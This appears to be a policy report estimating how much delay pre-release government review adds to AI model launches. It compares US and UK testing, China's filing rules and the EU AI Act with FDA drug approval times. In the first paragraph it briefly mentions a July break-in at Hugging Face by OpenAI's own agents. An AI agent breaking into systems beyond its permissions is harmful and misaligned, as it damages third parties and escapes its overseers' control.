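OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in Astra and would slow the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It also paused some internal work on the model to put stricter safeguards in place (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*). Astra was probably already behind schedule by then, since Fortune (2026) reported that its release had slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", a reference to the July break-in by OpenAI's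 own agents. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the slowdown, and promised it to paying users within days.

The US government reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The reported remark doesn't include how long the review took, and OpenAI had the most to gain from a clean result. UK AISI also tested the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily humans can monitor it.

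If Brockman is right, F was zero, and a review that took place within those 27 days added no delay. That overlap may help explain why a more capable model got through review more easily than GPT-5.6. Another likely reason is that OpenAI withheld the riskiest abilities from most users. Both released versions block the most advanced hacking abilities, and only a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government, got full access to them.

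CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI itself chose in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. Counting the days between announcement and release without checking who decided on the wait would therefore badly overstate the effect of government review.

### Which government tests first

Two governments can test a model at the same time or one after the other. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the United States test their models before the UK AI Security Institute does. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that Washington wanted to be sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their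 models with allies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report.

Anthropic had apparently already complied. It had not given UK AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1, and said that access was initially limited to US organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model to the institute. Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, and had helped test Fable 5 in the spring. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or the institute had tested those models after the Americans had finished.

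Testing in sequence delays a release only if the developer waits for the second result. If a US review takes 30 days and a British one takes eight, the two take 30 days in parallel and 38 in sequence, but nothing obliges the developer to wait the extra eight days for the British result. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to its American partners without a British test. Because of the request, Britain didn't see the model before release, but the reports contain no sign that the request delayed the release.

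Anthropic's partners outside the United States had to wait for access. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". A London bank that wanted to use Mythos 5.1 to look for flaws in its own software had to wait for that process, regardless of the announced launch date. Delay can therefore depend on where a customer is, which a single release date doesn't show.

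On 11 October, 17 days after the first press report of the request, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Parallel testing should be possible again, though a developer may still prefer to send a model to its own government first.

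### Other releases since August

The government finished its framework for Executive Order 14409 at the start of August 2026, so later releases are the best place to look for its effects. The easiest check is whether companies have slowed down. For Anthropic, that depends on where the count begins. Its flagship models came out an average of 59 days apart between August 2025 and late May 2026. The three gaps after Opus 4.8 were 12, 84 and 69 days, an average of 55, which is slightly shorter than before. Starting the count at Fable 5 leaves out the 12-day gap, so releases appear to have slowed.

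Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and Gemini 4 Carbon 28 days later, on 10 November. To give the government a full 30 days to test Carbon before release, Google would have had to submit it by 11 October, two days before Argon came out. So any review of Carbon either began before Argon's release or took less than 30 days. Carbon may also have fallen below the classified threshold and had no review under the framework.

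This reasoning works only because the two releases were so close together. It can't give a review time for the other autumn flagships (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2). A company could have submitted any of these long before its release, so the release date alone doesn't show whether the government took three days or six weeks.

### The dated cases

The ceiling in the table is the longest delay a pre-release review could have caused. This is the delay if the developer would otherwise have released the model on the day the review began or, for GPT-5.6, on the day the limited preview opened.

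| Case | Key dates | Ceiling on added delay | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI access 22 Sep 2025; release 29 Sep | 7 days | Testing probably fitted around the launch date, with little or no delay |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI testing from 13 Nov 2025; release 24 Nov | 11 days | As above, with a few days to spare if the eight days of testing ran without a break |
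| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo access 24 Jan 2026; release 5 Feb | 12 days, for a non-government tester | Apollo ran short of time and the launch went ahead |
| Fable 5 | Release 9 Jun 2026; off the market 12 Jun to 1 Jul | Does not apply | The government clearly caused 19 days of lost access, but after release |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview 26 Jun 2026; public release 9 Jul | 13 days | A government request probably caused most of the wait; OpenAI might have staged the release anyway |
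| GPT-6 Astra | Slowdown announced 7 Aug 2026; first release 3 Sep | Unknown, as the review has no public start date | OpenAI's own safety work accounts for the wait |
| Mythos 5.1 | In use at US organisations by Sep 2026 | Unknown | The US-first request cost Britain its early test; partners abroad waited |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld Sep 2026 | Does not apply | OpenAI chose not to release it |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Release 10 Nov 2026, 28 days after Argon | Unknown | A full 30-day review would have had to begin before Argon's release |

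## What do China's filing rules and Europe's AI Act show?

American reviews are new and, on paper, voluntary. China has had a compulsory system since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect, and hundreds of services have gone through it. Since August 2025, Europe's AI Act has required developers of the largest models to test them and deal with the risks, but they can launch without waiting for official approval.

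### Who has to file in China

China has no comprehensive AI law, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so the system is based on administrative rules. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), seven national authorities jointly issued the Measures. The Measures cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal research and use.

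The filing duty applies to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, but the rules don't define those criteria. In practice, the duty covers every public-facing AI service, including chatbots, image generators and models that outside software can call, wherever the developer is based, according to Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*.

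Despite its name, Pi and colleagues class China's "filing" as pre-market approval, because a company that hasn't completed it may be unable to launch. The company also risks fines or a forced takedown, and some app stores ask for a registration number before they list an app. Many companies seem to have launched without filing anyway. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits and Tree, reports that a campaign begun in April 2026 had acted against more than 14,000 AI products by July. Failure to file was one of its targets, alongside weak content filters and missing labels.

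A company with its own chatbot has to file its algorithm with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, as the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The first filing is largely a formality, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, while the second involves several rounds in which officials test the model directly. An app that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

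### The tests and the two stages

The company starts by testing itself. The current benchmark is a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and infringing copyright, and sets minimum sizes for the tests:

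| Item | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test the model's answers | 2,000 | 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the total | 98% |
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000 | |

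The company has to refresh the question banks at least once a month and the keywords once a week. It also has to reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

None of this should take months. At one minute per item, one person could check the answers to all 3,000 questions and 4,000 pieces of training text in about three working weeks. Leading developers, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, also helped draft the standard that sets out the tests. No category deals specifically with hacking ability, the main American concern, which takes longer to measure because testers have to work out what a model can do over long, complicated tasks.

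The company spends the rest of the time dealing with officials. It submits its self-assessment, keyword list, test questions and data-labelling rules online, then meets the provincial office for consultations and further tests. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage, and doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. The file then goes to the national CAC. Services that pass get a filing number, and the CAC publishes their names in batches.

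### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The number of filings has grown quickly. The figures below come from Cui (2025), Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The last row also includes the March and April additions from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

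| Date | Services filed, total | Apps registered, total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | |
| July 2025 | Over 490 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The system cleared about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 30 a month in the first four months of 2026. These figures are separate from the older algorithm register, which held 5,822 entries in November 2025. They are also an imperfect measure of demand for new products, because some local governments pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

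There is much less evidence on how long reviews take. The best figure comes from a Beijing city press conference in February 2026, where officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than any other city or province and about a quarter of the national total. But the officials were praising their own service, and the report doesn't specify the date from which the time was measured or whether the average covers every applicant. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for a registration, but it has some reason to make the process sound slow because vendors sell help with it.

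By a standard result from queueing theory, the number of cases under review in a steady system equals the number completed per month multiplied by the average review time in months. At 37 completions a month, a four-month average would mean about 148 services under review at any time, and a two-month average about 74. So if other provinces sped up as Beijing says it did, they could halve the wait and, after working off the backlog, complete the same number of services per month as before.

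### Has filing slowed the leading Chinese developers?

Two months is slightly longer than the 56-day median gap between recent flagship releases by American companies. If every new version needed a full filing, a Chinese developer releasing at that pace would nearly always have a model under review.

China's rules don't seem to require a new approval each time a company updates a model. Companies must report changes to their registered information within ten working days, and the national standard tells them to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. In October 2026, a Chinese telecoms licence for a new iPhone listed Alibaba's Qwen model under a filing number ending in 20230901, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). The ending looks like a date in September 2023, and Alibaba has released several generations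 of Qwen since then, apparently under the same number. A local office could still ask for more after a big change, since the standard doesn't say which updates count as important.

DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. It had only two entries there by November 2025. Algorithm registration is the easier of the two filings, so it doesn't show when DeepSeek's chatbot went through the official tests, but it suggests that a company can complete at least some of the paperwork while it is still building the model.

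Open-weight releases probably avoid most of the wait. The Measures do not explicitly exempt them, but because the rules cover services, publishing a model's weights does not appear to require a filing by itself. Whoever then runs the model for the Chinese public must file. A company that deploys or fine-tunes an open model itself needs a full filing, according to the filing consultancy AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* When Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open model, in July 2026, researchers and foreign companies could use it without waiting for a Chinese service to clear review.

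The strongest case for a real delay comes from the system's first months. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, 168 days later and just after the Measures took effect. Baidu must have spent some of that time improving the product, which had disappointed early viewers. But it opened Ernie as soon as it had official clearance, which suggests that approval was the last thing holding up the release.

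Filing has probably added little delay for later versions of an established chatbot. A direct test would need the dates on which developers considered each model ready, and they don't publish those. Comparing Chinese and American release dates wouldn't isolate the effect of filing, because Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips.

### Apple's long wait in China

Delays can be far longer for new kinds of product. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers, in the United States on 28 October 2024. Ma (2026) reports in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* that the features were still unavailable in China in March 2026, and that Apple said it was engaged in the country's regulatory process for AI models. The filing went through on 8 July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), 618 days after the American launch.

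Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616. If that is the date Apple applied, the review took about 13 months, but it could be the date of some other step.

Apple's wait may have been long because officials needed time to work out how to handle a new category of model. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes the seven phone services that the CAC cleared together as the first AI models tailored to smartphones that the regulator had approved. Five of the seven came from Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and Xiaomi, so the wait doesn't seem to be due to Apple being American. A model that runs on the phone itself can't rely on filters in a data centre, and the national standard has separate rules for it, such as regular keyword updates whenever the phone connects to a network.

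Apple didn't launch immediately after clearance either. Wallstreetcn reported that Apple still had to adapt the features for China and replace Google's image search. In mid-October Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, promised a test version for later that month. At least three of the 24 months between the American launch and the Chinese test version therefore came after clearance.

### What Europe asks for before a launch

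The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that frontier models generally exceed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. That usually happens during training, well before release. The developer must also evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

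The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on sale in Europe. The report sets out the test results, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

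In the terms used earlier, Europe has a notification system with strong powers after launch, not prior approval. A developer can launch a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond. The Commission can later demand information, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. It gained the power to impose those fines in August 2026.

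The Code comes closest to setting a review window when it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is four weeks, nearly the same as the 30 days in the American order. But this time is for the testers, who can be the developer's own staff, and testing can run alongside other preparation. Outside testers have usually had far less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe access ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days, and warn that longer tests could interfere with release schedules.

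Developers could avoid much of that interference by handing models over earlier. For a minor update, Charnock and colleagues think basic access and little technical information might be enough. That would ease the problem of repeat submissions.

### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products have reached the European Union months after the United States. The AI Act, which people often blame, doesn't explain the best-known cases very well.

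| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap | Reason given at the time | Main area of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 21 Mar 2023 | 13 Jul 2023 | 114 days | Google said it had been consulting privacy regulators | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | 27 Sep 2023 | 20 Mar 2025 | 540 days | In June 2024 Meta blamed an Irish request to delay training on Europeans' posts | Privacy |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images | 25 Sep 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | No launch date | Meta called European regulation "unpredictable" | Mainly privacy, according to Axios |
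| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | 28 Oct 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 154 days | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act | Competition |

Bard came out in Europe a year before the AI Act entered into force. All four American launches came before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Companies may have held back partly because they expected those duties, but their stated reasons were mostly about older laws. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the duties started. That is only one model, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, but it shows that the new duties didn't force a later European launch.

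Bard is the most useful case for measuring added delay, because its planned European launch date became public. In June 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had intended to launch that week but hadn't supplied enough information about how it would protect people's data. Google launched Bard in Europe about a month later, so the regulator's intervention probably accounts for around 30 of the 114 days. Google may have spent some of the rest preparing for privacy law, but it also had to add languages and get the product ready for more users.

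Bard opened in Britain on the same day as in the United States, although British privacy law was almost identical to the EU's, so the wording of the law can't by itself explain the difference between Britain and the EU. How regulators chose to apply it, and how Google expected them to, must have mattered too.

Apple's case offers a cleaner comparison because the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open some of their products to competitors, covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Apple released Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU in October 2024, at the same time as in the United States, but kept it off iPhones there until March 2025. The AI features were much the same on both devices, so a general objection to European AI rules can't explain the iPhone delay. However, Apple chose how to respond to the Act. It was fighting the Commission over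 it, and a company in that position has an incentive to let a rule it dislikes inconvenience its customers.

The gap between a product's launch in the United States and its later launch in another region is therefore the longest delay that the region's rules could have caused, assuming the product would not have launched there first without them. The gap doesn't show which rule caused the delay or how long the company would have waited anyway. Lists of late launches also omit products that launched everywhere on the same day, so an average based on them would overstate how much European rules delay launches.

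## How much time does drug approval take, and how much of it is review?

Since 1938, companies in the United States have had to submit new medicines to the government before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews them, publishes its review times every year, so there is much better evidence on delay for drugs than for AI models. A new drug usually takes seven to ten years from its first human trial to reach the market, and the FDA's review takes about one of those years. Companies spend most of the rest producing the evidence the FDA will review.

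### From the laboratory to the market

A company first looks for a promising compound and tests it in cells and animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials and waits 30 days. Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits all the results, and the FDA decides whether the drug may go on sale.

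| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Discovery in the laboratory | 4.5 years |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year |
| Wait before human trials | Up to 30 days |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years |
| Application and review | 1.3 years |

The laboratory figures are older averages from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The trial and review figures cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Trials and review together take 10.5 years from the start of phase 1, and review makes up 12% of that time. Including laboratory work raises the total to 16 years and lowers the review's share to 8%.

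The FDA reviews the company's reports of these trials, as the medical overview *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* explains, and does not run any of the trials itself. A drug company therefore has to finish most of its testing before the review begins. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, run their own tests on AI models.

Medians are lower than averages because a few drugs take a very long time. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval for 405 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The fastest, the lung cancer drug osimertinib, took 984 days, and some took over 20 years. More recent figures for the median length of clinical development are higher, at 8.9 years in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) and 10 years in 2025 (IQVIA, *Accelerating Drug Development From First in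 Human to Approval*, 2026). Review times barely changed between those two years, so the increase must have come from other parts of the process.

Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, recorded three dates for each of 340 drugs: when the company applied to start human trials, when it asked for approval and when it got it. These dates make it possible to separate the time spent on trials from the time spent on review. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* does the same for about 60 cancer drugs.

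| Drugs | Human trials | Review | Review's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 drugs in no expedited programme, approved 2015–2022 | 7.2 years | About 1.1 years | 13% |
| 196 drugs in an expedited programme, approved 2015–2022 | 6.0 years | About 1.0 year | 14% |
| Cancer drugs | 6.3 years | 0.5 years | 7% |

The first two review times are approximate because each is the difference between two medians. The datasets still give fairly similar results, with review taking between a fourteenth and a seventh of the time from first human trial to approval.

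Companies spend more time between trials than the FDA takes for a standard review. The IQVIA Institute put these gaps at 17 months per drug in 2024, and its *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025, to about 20 months, compared with roughly 12 for a standard review. Companies use some of this time for useful work, such as analysing results and raising money for the next trial. They also spend some of it waiting for the FDA, which aims to hold the meeting that normally follows phase 2 within 70 days of a request.

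Trials delay drugs, but they also protect patients. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, according to the industry association BIO. Most of the others drop out because they are unsafe or don't work well enough, or because the company drops them for commercial reasons. Without trials, many of these drugs would have reached patients, and some would have harmed them.

### The 30-day wait before human trials

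The wait before phase 1 is the closest thing in drug regulation to a 30-day AI review. The company can start the trial when this fixed period ends unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", which it does if it thinks the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk. The hold lasts until the company has dealt with the problem.

Holds are fairly uncommon. In a 2016 study, Lapteva and Pariser counted 125 holds among one year's 1,410 applications, or about 9%. When a company sends a complete answer to a hold, the FDA tries to respond within 30 days. For answers it received in the year to September 2025, it had met that deadline 197 times and missed it 25 times, a rate just under its 90% target.

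Thirty days is less than 1% of the typical time from first human trial to approval. The FDA can work this fast because at this stage it only has to decide whether a small trial with close medical supervision is safe enough to begin. It does not judge whether the drug works until several years later.

### User fees and the review clock

In 1991, the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Drug companies and patient groups, especially people with AIDS, wanted faster decisions. The agency didn't have enough reviewers, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more.

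Under the compromise set out in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA collected $1.458 billion in these fees. Together with public money, they paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

Under the current goals, the FDA should decide on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within ten. Priority status is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The decision can be a rejection, and if the FDA misses the goal for an application, the company still can't sell the drug.

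According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for 2025, the agency first takes up to 60 days to check that an application is complete enough to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, and for new biological products such as vaccines and antibodies, the six or ten months start after those 60 days, so the deadlines are eight and twelve months from submission. If the company sends in a major new study or analysis during the review, the FDA can add three months, once per review. The FDA can therefore take 15 months from submission to finish a "ten-month" review and still meet its deadline.

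In 2025, the median time to approval was 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones. The priority median was exactly 8.0 months in seven of the ten years from 2016 to 2025. Reviewers evidently work to the deadline, and few new drugs are approved much before it. The standard median rose to 15.0 months in 2023, which the FDA attributes partly to an unusual number of three-month extensions.

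### When the FDA turns an application down

If the FDA does not approve an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The company can fix them and resubmit. The FDA then aims to decide within two months if the changes are minor, such as new label wording, and within six if they are substantial.

Each round of review has its own deadline, and the clock stops while the company addresses the FDA's objections. Suppose the FDA rejects a standard application after 12 months, the company needs nine months to run another study, and the second review takes six. The FDA has met every deadline, but 27 months have passed between the first submission and the second decision.

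Brown and colleagues found that drugs that weren't approved in the first round took 829 days longer to go from submission to approval than drugs that were. A second review should take no more than about six months, so most of the extra time probably went to companies fixing problems with their applications, though some drugs needed more than two rounds. The FDA reports that it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round, among those submitted in the 2024 fiscal year.

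If 32% of standard applications fail the first time and each failure adds 829 days, the average delay across all standard applications is roughly 265 days, nearly as long as the ten-month review itself. A company could therefore save more time, on average, by submitting better evidence the first time than by getting the FDA to review applications slightly faster.

### Recent performance

For applications from the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA decided 38 of 40 priority cases and 27 of 29 standard ones on time, counting only new active ingredients and biological products. Another four standard cases were still within their deadlines. For the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA had decided only 22 applications by the end of September 2025, all on time, and just four of those were standard. Standard applications from that year had at least 12 months before their deadlines, so most were not yet due.

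The FDA shows signs of strain. It lost many staff in 2025 and, because of a government hiring freeze, filled only 17 of the 44 review posts it had promised to fill that year. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had over 1,000 vacancies in November 2026. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports a calculation by RBC Capital Markets analysts that the agency made 78% of its drug approvals on time in the second half of 2025, compared with the usual 85–90%. The analysts' count includes new uses for existing drugs and covers a later period than the FDA's own, so the two don't necessarily contradict each other.

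A drop from around 88% to 78% is smaller than one might expect after such large cuts, and the full effects may take time to appear. The agency seems to have prioritized reviews over other work. In 2025, it missed deadlines for a public workshop, a manufacturing strategy and guidelines on trial statistics, and it attributed several of these delays to staff losses or a lack of resources. Late guidelines could eventually slow trials, and the review statistics would not include that delay.

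### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced a pilot programme that aimed to cut reviews to one or two months. Companies could get a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher for a drug that served one of five goals, such as making drugs more affordable or moving their production to the United States. Voucher holders got more contact with FDA staff, and a panel of senior officials met to discuss each application.

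By 12 November 2026, the FDA had awarded vouchers for 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The FDA approved several at least eight months sooner than it would have under the normal process. They include a weight-loss pill and the first gene therapy for inherited hearing loss, so the programme was not limited to simple cases.

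The voucher programme may already be over. Reuters reported that day that the FDA had shelved it, although the health department says it is still running. The FDA has issued no new vouchers since Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the programme, left in May. Reuters also found that the last two voucher drugs approved had not gone through the special panel, and one of them, a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do.

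The programme was controversial from the start. Critics suspected that it favoured companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands for lower prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The FDA had also begun to publish its rejection letters, which would have helped outsiders judge its decisions. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that publication seems to have stopped too.

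The results are good evidence that the FDA can review some applications in far less than a year if it prioritises them, but it could already do that before. Brown and colleagues list three drugs that won approval 75 to 78 days after a complete submission, including the Covid-19 treatment remdesivir in 2020. Official review times can also understate how long a review took, because voucher holders could submit their applications in parts and staff may have read much of the material before the last part arrived. The FDA already knew remdesivir well, having authorised it for emergency use three months before the company applied for full approval.

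It is much less clear that the FDA could review every drug this quickly. Twenty-two vouchers over about a year is few compared with the roughly 75 new active ingredients and biological products that companies submit annually. Reviewers who prioritize one application have less time for the others, so a priority scheme with no extra staff can speed up some drugs partly by slowing the rest. Nobody seems to have measured whether that happened here. It is also too early to judge whether the faster reviews missed any safety problems.

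Companies will pay for faster review. An older type of voucher, which its holder can sell, moves a drug from the ten-month review goal to the six-month one. Brown and colleagues note that these vouchers have sold for $100 million or more, or nearly $1 million for each day saved.

### The 1962 law and the fall in new drugs

Until 1962, the FDA judged new drugs on safety alone. A company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, and the agency could extend the wait to 180 days. After thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

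In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the law reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of about 41 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from before the law, using past demand for medicines to predict the number of new ones. The model predicted that, without the law, the number of new drugs each year would have stayed about the same, so he blamed the law for the whole drop.

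He also looked for benefits. If the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, drugs introduced after 1962 should have held their sales better than earlier ones, because doctors would have had less reason to stop prescribing them. He found little difference. Overall, he estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

Critics have pointed out that the number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, three years before the law, and that the thalidomide disaster would probably have made companies and doctors more careful even without it. They also object that a count of new drugs gives the same weight to a minor variation on an existing pill as to a new antibiotic, although the law was supposed to discourage products that added little.

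His measure of benefits is also doubtful, because it assumes that doctors could tell from experience which drugs worked. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it judged nearly a third of them (1,051 of 3,443 products) ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

Other countries offer a better comparison. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain, which didn't require proof of effectiveness at the time. Between the start and the end of the 1960s, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, but much of the decline had other causes. The comparison is imperfect because British companies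 also wanted to sell in America and so had to meet its rules.

### The drug lag

The stricter law also seems to have made Americans wait longer for drugs that already existed elsewhere. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the new drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 in nine areas of medicine. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came out first in Britain. Of those available in only one country, Britain had nearly four times as many as the United States. Wardell called the difference the "drug lag".

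For most of that period, Britain's system was voluntary. From 1964, drug companies promised not to market a new medicine against the advice of an expert committee, which looked mainly at safety. British patients therefore got new drugs sooner under a review that was both voluntary and less demanding about evidence, so Wardell's counts can't separate the effect of compulsory review from the effect of requiring more evidence.

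They also don't show whether British patients were better off. Some of the drugs that reached Britain first improved the treatment of asthma and heart disease. But in 1970 British doctors also began prescribing practolol, a heart drug that the FDA never approved. Its maker had to withdraw it from general use a few years later because it damaged some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining.

The lag later reversed. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared new drugs that the American, European and Canadian regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. The median first review took 303 days at the FDA, 352 in Canada and 366 in Europe. Of the 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% were approved first in the United States. Of the 154 approved in both the United States and Canada, 86% were approved first in the United States.

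Faster review can explain only part of this. The FDA's median lead over Europe was 63 days, and companies often apply first in the United States because it is the most profitable market. The study also includes only drugs that won approval, so it doesn't show how quickly each regulator rejected bad ones. But it shows that a regulator can hold drugs to a strict standard of evidence and still review them relatively quickly. The FDA still demanded proof that drugs worked, as it had in Wardell's time, but by then it had many more reviewers and a deadline.

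### What faster review was worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated how much sooner drugs had reached the market because of the first ten years of user fees, and what those extra months were worth to patients and companies. They put the total at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

They then estimated an extreme upper limit on the harm from faster review by blaming it for every year of life lost to drugs that companies had submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. The total was 56,000 years, well below the lowest estimate of the benefit.

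The estimate of years of life gained is less reliable than it sounds. Philipson and colleagues estimated the value of earlier access from drug sales and divided it by $100,000 for each year of life, rather than counting patients who survived because a drug came out early. This method overstates the benefit of any drug that sold well but did little for patients. Their upper limit on harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with new safety warnings. The study makes a good case that faster review helped patients overall, but not that every part of the speed-up was harmless.

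### Approvals just before the deadline

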